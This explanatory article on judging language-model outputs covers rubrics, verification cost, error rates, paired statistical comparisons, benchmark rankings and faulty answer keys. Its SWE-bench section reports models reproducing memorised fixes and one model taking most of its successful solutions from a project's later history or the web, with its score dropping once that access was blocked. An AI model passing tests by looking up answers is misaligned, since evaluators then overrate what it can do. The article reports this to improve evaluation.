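# Judging language model output with and without a reference answer

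## What a reference answer does, and three ways of lacking one

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, such as an answer to a question, a summary, code or a long report. Evaluation means finding out how good those outputs are. Some tasks have a reference answer, which people accepted as correct in advance, so an evaluator can tell whether the output is right by comparing the two. Much of the work that people now give language models has no reference answer, so evaluators have to rely on agreed criteria, expert opinion, other models, or whatever parts of the output a person can check directly.

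### How a scored test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The model receives each task, or test item, as text and answers it. A program then compares the answer with the item's reference answer and scores it, usually 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The full set of reference answers is called the answer key. The program averages the scores at the end, so a model whose answers match on 150 of 200 questions has an accuracy of 75%.

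Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the same procedure as an average error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

Here *f* is the model, *n* the number of items, *x<sub>i</sub>* one item and *y<sub>i</sub>* its reference answer. The scoring rule ℓ might return 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Under that rule, the model above has an error of 50/200, or 0.25. One of their examples is MNIST, an old benchmark for identifying handwritten digits, which has only ten possible answers and a trivial scoring rule.

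Checking an answer against a reference is harder when the answer is in ordinary language. A model may answer "one half", "0.5" or "50 per cent", and a program that looks for "1/2" will reject all three. The best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Evaluators often get around it with multiple choice, where the model can only pick from a short list. They also match strings of text, ask another model to grade the answers, or pay people to do it. For computer code, a set of tests usually replaces the reference answer, and the evaluator runs the model's code to see whether it produces the right results.

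An answer key fixes the standard, so two laboratories that score the same output with the same key and the same mechanical rule reach the same verdict. Repeating the scoring also takes little effort, because whoever wrote the key has already done the hard thinking. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes this as front-loading the research, so that anyone with the key can check a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem in moments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, gives scalability and consistency as the attractions of automatic grading. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly recommends automated benchmarks, particularly to organisations short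 of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose.

A key also makes the result less dependent on the marker's ability. A clerk who knows no chemistry can use a key to mark a chemistry exam. Without one, the marker has to know enough chemistry to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Such markers become harder to find as models improve. Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls this an existential problem for benchmarking, because once models surpass the people who evaluate them, researchers run out of ways to test new models.

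An answer key can still be wrong, because the people who write it make mistakes. Ground truth is what is correct, whether or not anyone has recorded it.

### Three situations without a key

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing benchmark tasks, describes a rough test for whether a task is well specified, in which two experts each write a program to check answers based on the task description. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one program will also pass the other. Tasks like "make this game more fun" fail this test, and the guide advises rejecting them.

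Tasks that lack a reference answer can be rejected from a benchmark but not avoided elsewhere, and writers on the subject tend to group them all together as "hard to verify" or "fuzzy". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Another post there, *benchmarking real work*, separates tasks with an unclear goal from tasks with a clear goal whose completion is hard to check. The second group needs to be split again, because an answer that nobody knows poses a different problem from one that somebody could look up at great expense.

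The first way a task can lack a reference answer is by having an unclear goal. For example, a shop owner might ask a model for a diagram of how an order moves from the website to the warehouse. Two competent engineers would draw different diagrams, both good. If an evaluator picked one of them as the reference, a program comparing the model's diagram with it would penalise harmless differences. The same is true of essays. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026), an IBM study that uses diagrams as one of its cases, calls such tasks ill-defined. The diagram task is ill-defined because there is no agreement on what counts as a good diagram. Having many right answers would not alone make it ill-defined. Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", also has many right answers, but the standard for judging them is clear.

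The remedy is to agree on this before looking at the output. People write down what they want in a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, and then a person or a model scores the output against it. The shop owner might require every step from payment to dispatch and care less about layout. The task still has no right answer, so the score measures only how well the output meets the criteria, and it will miss anything important that they leave out.

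A question can also lack a reference answer because the answer is unknown. Suppose someone half remembers the plot of a science-fiction story and asks an internet forum for the title. The standard is clear, since a reply either names the right story or doesn't, but the question may go unanswered for years. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, some of this kind and many others from mathematics and the sciences. A rubric for clarity or style doesn't help here, because a fluent, well-organised reply can still name the wrong story.

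Eliminating wrong answers can help. If the person read the story in 1985, a checker can rule out a book published in 1992 without knowing the correct title. Nie and colleagues built automatic checks on this principle and called them "validators" because their main purpose is to rule out false answers, leaving human experts to confirm those that remain. In mathematics, checking can go further. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can establish that an answer is correct even though nobody had it beforehand.

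In other cases there is no reference answer, but anyone could check the model's output given enough time. A model might write a company a market report with four hundred figures and statements of fact, each of which has a source somewhere. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which the model has to copy the number in row 2, column 3 of a particular table from each of many PDF files. The tables have irregular names, and some are blurry images. To check one answer, a person has to repeat the whole task by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number.

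The company can ration its checking. It can check a random sample of the claims to estimate how many are wrong, and check every one of the few claims on which its decision depends. It can also run a cheap, imperfect checker over all the claims and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This gives it reference answers for some of the claims. The person looking for the lost story can't do this, which is a good reason to treat the two situations separately. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* similarly forecasts that AI will take over expensive-to-check work much sooner than the other hard-to-check kinds.

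*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses part of this division mathematically. It takes *X* as the input and *Y* as the correct output, and considers the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known, written *H*(*Y*|*X*). If this is zero, the input alone determines the right answer and the task is "fully verifiable". If some further context would determine the answer, the task is "ideally verifiable". If uncertainty would remain whatever context were added, as with matters of taste, the task is unverifiable. The essay belongs in this last class. The open mathematical question is fully verifiable, because the term means only that a single right answer exists, and the paper warns that such an answer may still be out of computational reach.

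One output can combine all of these difficulties. The market report has four hundred checkable claims, perhaps a forecast that nobody can confirm yet, and a structure that readers will disagree about. Sorting these parts and judging each with a suitable method makes more sense than looking for a single method that covers the whole report.

### When checking is easier than producing

People hope to judge outputs without a reference answer largely because checking an answer can take far less work than producing one. Sudoku is the standard illustration. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints. Checking a filled-in grid, as Bonato (2018) explains, means scanning each row, column and three-by-three box to see that every digit from 1 to 9 occurs exactly once, which takes 27 short, simple scans.

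*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* compares its ideally verifiable tasks to NP, which is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. P is roughly the class for which it can quickly find one, and whether the two classes are the same is still an open question. In the analogy, the missing context corresponds to the certificate, the extra information that makes a check quick. The paper describes a structural similarity and does not claim a formal equivalence.

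The work needed to check an answer depends on the answer as well as the task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) therefore measures that work for each claim. Suppose the equations are *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4, and the proposed solution is *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Substituting these values into the second equation gives 2, which is enough to show that the solution is wrong. Confirming the correct solution, *x* = 7 and *y* = 3, requires checking both equations. For logic puzzles, the paper measures the work of rejecting an answer by *k*, the smallest number of clues that cannot all hold if the answer is true. A wrong answer that contradicts a single clue has a *k* of 1. Another wrong answer to the same puzzle may conflict only with five clues taken together, and a checker could easily miss that conflict.

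For other tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it, and following someone else's code. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that for some tasks a checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. Questions of memory are an example. A person who does not know the year of a treaty will not recognise a wrong year, but with an encyclopaedia they can check it in seconds. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what information the checker has available.

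Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei adds the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, gives the example of a book summary. Gibberish is easy to spot, but an evaluator may have to read the book to validate a coherent summary. Long arguments that draw on many sources are even harder to check. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that its own team had trouble with research reports because a single sentence may combine evidence from several sources, depend on the surrounding text for its meaning, and draw a comparison that none of the sources draws. A research report also has no complete list of requirements like the rules of sudoku, and its worst fault may be a study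 that it leaves out.

One response is to have a second model check the output. Yang calls this circular when checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because it is then unclear how much credibility the second model adds. The objection is weaker for a sudoku than for the pile of PDFs, because a sudoku is much easier to check than to solve.

### Judging a model and judging one output

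A benchmark score describes a model's performance over many items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two possible meanings of that score. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on a larger population of similar questions. To infer generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test items be independent of the model (it must not have trained on them), that they be independent draws from the same population as the new questions, and that there be enough of them.

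Both quantities are averages, so a person can't use them to tell whether a particular output is correct. Suppose a model answers 95% of some population of legal questions correctly, and a tenant asks it one more. If the tenant's question is typical of that population, the chance of a wrong answer is about one in twenty. If the question is unlike anything in the test, even that estimate is a guess.

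Averaging over many items also reduces the effect of a checker's random mistakes. If a checker gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random, while comparing two models on a thousand items, the mistakes affect both models alike, so the better model will probably still score higher unless the two are close. The same checker judging a single output has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Conversely, a single sudoku grid can be correct beyond doubt and still reveal very little about how the model would do on the next hundred.

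### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker, human or machine, can go wrong by missing an error or by raising an alarm over something that is correct. The usual measures follow from counting both. Take a report with 500 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a checker that flags 85:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 45 | 405 | 450 |
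| Total | 85 | 415 | 500 |

The base rate is the share of items that contain an error, here 50 out of 500, or 10%. Recall is the share of errors that the checker finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors, here 40 out of 85, or about 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags, here 45 out of 450, or 10%. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which is 53% here.

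Precision depends heavily on the base rate of wrong claims. Suppose the same checker reads a better report, with only 10 wrong claims among the 500. At the same recall it finds 8 of them, and at the same false-alarm rate it flags 49 of the 490 correct claims. Only 8 of its 57 alarms are then real, a precision of 14%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wasted check.

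Precision is also easier to measure than recall. Someone can check the 85 flagged claims and count how many are really wrong. For recall, they would also need to know about the 10 errors the checker missed, which are among the 415 claims it passed. They can check all 415, estimate from a sample, or try the checker on material where the errors are already known. Nie and colleagues had this problem with their validators for unsolved questions. They used Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions that has an answer key, as a surrogate, assuming that a checker that does well there will also do well where no key exists.

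## Ranking two model versions on a fixed test

A company that uses version A of a language model has to decide whether to move to version B. If it has a benchmark with an answer key that it trusts, it can compare the two in five steps:

1. Fix the questions, the wording of the prompts, the model settings and the scoring rule before either version runs. As *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) notes, rewording a question or reordering its answer options can lower scores substantially even when the meaning stays the same.
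2. Run both versions on the same items.
3. Score every answer with the same rule, and keep the score for each item as well as the total.
4. On each item, subtract A's score from B's.
5. Report the average difference, its standard error and the number of items.

The standard error measures how far a result would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test with a new sample of similar questions. Many evaluators leave it out. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, the field has mostly treated a score as an exact measurement, when it is a noisy estimate. The formulas below come from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at the AI company Anthropic.

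### Separate and paired comparison

Suppose version A answers a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of *n* questions correctly. If the evaluator treats the two versions' results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference combines the two individual ones:

$$SE_A=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}},\qquad SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

A paired comparison starts from the difference on each item, *d<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise:

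$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}$$

If A scores 78% and B scores 80% on 1,000 questions, their standard errors are 1.31 and 1.26 percentage points, which combine to a standard error of 1.82 for the difference. The two-point difference is about 1.1 standard errors. Evaluators commonly require at least 1.96, because two equally good versions would differ by that much or more by chance about one time in twenty. By that standard, the company has no good evidence that B is better.

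The item-by-item results contain more information:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| A wrong | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The average difference is still two points, but the paired standard error is 0.77 points, so the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average difference, narrows from between −1.6 and 5.6 points to between 0.5 and 3.5.

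The same data now support a firmer conclusion because the two versions mostly find the same questions hard. A harder set of questions would have lowered both scores but barely changed the difference between them. The unpaired formula assumes that the versions' successes are unrelated. If they were, we would expect about 176 questions that only B answers correctly and 156 that only A does, and a lead of 20 among 332 disagreements could easily be luck. Here the versions disagree on only 60 questions, and B is correct on 40 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 between 1% and 2% of the time.

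Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation *r* between the two versions' item scores, which is 0.82 in this example:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If a developer publishes the correlation between the two versions' scores, a reader can make a paired comparison without the individual answers. If only the two totals are public, the reader can make only an unpaired comparison.

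Counting wins across benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In Miller's invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two benchmarks out of three. It leads by 3.1 points on a programming test and 2.7 on multilingual arithmetic, and trails by 2.5 on a mathematics test. But the programming test has only 164 questions, and the paired standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. The standard error is 1.7 for arithmetic and 0.7 for mathematics, so only Galleon's win in mathematics is large enough to distinguish from noise.

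A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant to the company, and an average gain can hide losses on some kinds of questions. The company would benefit from reading the 20 questions that only A got right. If most of them concern invoices and the company processes invoices, it may want to keep A.

### Repeated runs, related questions and the size of the test

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same version can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. According to *evalci*, a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. Running each question *K* times and averaging reduces this noise. For one version's average score, Miller splits the variance as follows:

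$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is the version's long-run average score on a question, which varies with the question's difficulty, and *σ<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is the variance from run to run on question *i*. More runs shrink only the second term. If the questions range evenly from ones the version always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions. The evaluator also has to average the runs into one score per question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent of each other.

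Miller advises against lowering the temperature setting to make a model's answers less random, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. On a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero turns a 60% chance of answering a question correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into zero. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which rerunning the test cannot reduce.

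Related questions cause a similar problem. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them together. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group *c* before squaring:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The correction can be large. Miller applied the single-model version of this formula to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. In the worked example, suppose the 1,000 items were 250 questions in four languages each, and the versions' results never depended on the language. The test would then contain 250 independent observations, the standard error would double, and B's lead would fall from 2.6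 standard errors to 1.3.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. As a safeguard, the paper's method includes a comparison of two samples from the same model. There is no real difference between them, so a procedure that keeps reporting one is faulty.

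The evaluator can also work out beforehand how many questions the test needs. To detect a true difference *δ* with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false finding when there is none, the number is:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 independent questions if the variance is 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable. Detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many, about 8,700. Repeated runs help when questions are scarce and the model's answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

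### Do rankings carry over to other data?

All of this concerns new questions of the same kind as those in the test, but the company's own work will differ from the test in subject, wording and difficulty. Moritz Hardt argues that rankings often stay the same under such a change, while scores don't. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers reused public test sets for years, against the advice of statistics textbooks, and still made real progress. This is less surprising if benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models.

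The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers developed image-recognition models through the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on a new test set built by following the original procedure, but the order of the models barely changed. On one version of the new set, none of the thirteen leading models moved more than one place, and most of the swaps were between models that had been practically tied.

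A test set built the same way as the original is a mild challenge. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each. They excluded ImageNet's categories and took pictures from the web by matching captions to category definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A program trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent ones, and trained them from scratch on the new data. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they fixed the tuning budget in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank.

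The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower on ImageNot, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the relative gains had a correlation of 0.99 across the two datasets. They conclude that a good benchmark should mainly provide robust rankings, and that it may not need clean labels to do so.

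This is strong evidence about large steps in ability but weaker evidence about small ones, because designs spread over a decade are easier to rank than two successive versions of one product. When Salaudeen and Hardt retrained models on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, with different random starting points, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They also mention earlier work in which rankings did not transfer cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets. They claim only that benchmarks can track progress, and leave open whether a score validly measures what a model can do.

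The image results give some reason to expect that a language model with a clear lead on a test resembling the company's work will also lead on the work itself, but a score of 80% is no reason to expect 80% of the company's answers to be right. Before anyone drew the wider conclusion, Freiesleben and Zezulka would ask for further evidence that the test properly represents the task and that the result holds up on other reasonable tests of it. Every design in the image experiments also learned from the same training data, an advantage that most comparisons of language models lack.

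### When one model has prepared for the test

Developers train language models on different, often secret, collections of text. One model may have been trained on thousands of questions like those in the benchmark, and another on hardly any. The first model can then score higher without being better at anything else, even if its training data did not include the test questions themselves.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They used 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They tested each model as it was, then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) separately on each benchmark's training examples. They tried three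 learning rates, kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions, and tested again. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree in their ranking of models. It is the number of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

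| Average agreement (Kendall's tau) | Models as they are | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Initial agreement was low for mathematics, so anyone who picked a model by its score on one mathematics test would often have picked a different model using the other test.

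The improvement suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but it doesn't show that equal preparation reveals which model is best for every purpose. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's 2025 version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it. This factor correlated with the computing power used in the models' original training. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement may be due to large models outscoring small ones. Two versions of similar size could still be hard to rank.

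Most of the benchmarks were also multiple choice, and only two required the model to write out an answer. The method needs a training set for the task and the ability to fine-tune the models, which many users lack.

It also measures what a model could do after training, which may differ from what it does today. The 2025 version recommended making the procedure a default part of benchmarking. The 2026 version calls it complementary and keeps direct testing for models that people will use as they are. The 2026 position seems right. A hospital choosing a model to train further on its own records should care about how well the model could perform after that training. The company choosing between A and B will use its choice without further training, so it should test both directly. Where it can, it should use fresh questions from its own work, because neither version is likely to have been trained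 on them.

### Averages over many tasks

Even when the results on each task are fair, someone has to combine them into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins.

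Win rates depend on which other models are present. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, to which they then add a fourth, S:

| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q each win 10 comparisons and R wins 7, so P and Q tie for first. S loses to Q on all nine tasks but to P on only six, so adding S puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of P, Q and R is unchanged on every task. This also happens in practice. Zhang and Hardt took the accuracy ranking of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, and first ranked only the top fifth of the models. When they added the weaker models, the order among the top ones changed.

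The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that if a rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates handles any possible set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single voter decide everything, then its order of two candidates will sometimes depend on how voters rank a third.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But the ranking then depends on the size of the gaps between models. Suppose P beats Q by 10 points on one task and loses by 8 on another, so it leads by one point on average. If someone replaces half of the first task's reference answers with random ones, P still wins that task, but by only about 5 points, so Q leads by about 1.5 on average. Zhang and Hardt found large changes of this kind on the OpenLLM leaderboard. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine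 rankings, the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more an irrelevant change could alter the final order.

Mixing accuracy with speed or cost causes the same trouble. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, by averaging their places for accuracy, response time and answer length. In high school world history, adding the weak model Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Majority voting among the measures sometimes produced no ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The trouble can be avoided when the measures are suitably related, for example when the models can be placed along a line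 so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from its best point. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that a biased selection can unfairly favour some types of model over others, and that when a benchmark averages its scores, a poor result on a single task may keep a model from ranking well. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings vary substantially from subject to subject even within MMLU.

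*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* argues that adding tasks to a benchmark brings little independent evidence, because the tasks often share sources and design choices. Using different kinds of task does help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of tests in which models carry out multi-step work, estimates that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. This figure concerns how well a ranking would hold up across varied tasks, while Zhang and Hardt measured how far the worst irrelevant change could disturb it. A broad benchmark can do better on the first measure and worse on the second, so the two results are compatible.

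When a user is choosing only between A and B, comparing them directly avoids the problem of third models. The result still depends on the weights, which depend on what the user needs. Suppose a company finds that B scores 3 points higher than A on contract questions and 4 points lower on arithmetic, each with a standard error of 1. With equal weights, B is half a point worse. If 70% of the company's work is contracts, B is 0.9 points better. Both averages are within about 1.2 standard errors of zero, while the separate differences are 3 and 4 standard errors from zero. The company could use B for contracts and A for arithmetic.

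## Finding out whether the answer key can still be trusted

The company choosing between versions A and B assumed that its answer key was correct. Large keys usually contain some mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. A few bad reference answers barely affect the score of a model that fails half the questions, because most of its lost marks come from its own errors. Once a model fails almost none, those same bad answers may account for most of the marks it loses.

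### What wrong reference answers do to a score

Suppose a test has 200 questions and 20 of the reference answers, or 10%, are wrong. A model that is always right matches the key on the other 180 questions and scores 90%. In general, if a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, the expected score is

$$\text{score}=(1-w)\,a+w\,m$$

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* is how often it matches the key on the faulty ones. A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − *w*, which people often call the noise ceiling.

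Small differences between scores near the ceiling mean little. Suppose model C makes two mistakes on the 180 sound questions and model D makes four. If neither matches a wrong reference answer, C scores 89% and D scores 88%, a gap that could easily be luck. If D happens to give the key's wrong answer on three of the 20 faulty questions, it scores 89.5% and overtakes the better model. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because a model can only reach it by giving wrong answers that match the key.

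Errors in answer keys have changed how models rank. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top on the revised set. Such errors also spread, because people build new benchmarks out of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels in later benchmarks to GSM8K and to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

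### Tests that reject correct code, and answers that leak

The tests used in coding benchmarks can be wrong in more ways than a written reference answer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model sees a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks. In one, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

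That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model working only from the descriptions would be unlikely to score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the tasks come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from the description alone. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Such leaks help a model more when the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the arbitrary name the tests expect.

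OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit judged the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

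- AI agents ran the tests and searched the surrounding code, to see whether a careful programmer could have inferred the missing details. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before they looked at the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

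Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher.

Hyrax (2026) accordingly puts the noise ceiling at about 70%, but this is the share of sound tasks, and scores can exceed it. The best models had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A model with that score passes 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher.

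Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Months earlier, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong about 100 randomly chosen tasks, had described many tests that barely checked the required function. It also describes a test that demands a wrong answer, namely that the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is false. (A pass can overstate the quality of the work even when the tests are sound, since software maintainers would reject many passing changes, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found.)

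Models can also look up the answers. Hyrax describes an investigation by the software company Cursor, which found that 63% of the successful solutions by one model, Opus 4.8 Max, had come from the project's later history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed to look up all of those solutions, so it could apparently work out most of them on its own.

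### Scores bunched near the top

Even a perfect answer key is little help in ranking the best models once they all score about the same. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The top three scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, so two questions separate first place from third. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, so its *GPQA Diamond* is now an archive.

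Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for this problem. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Their index compares the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

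$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

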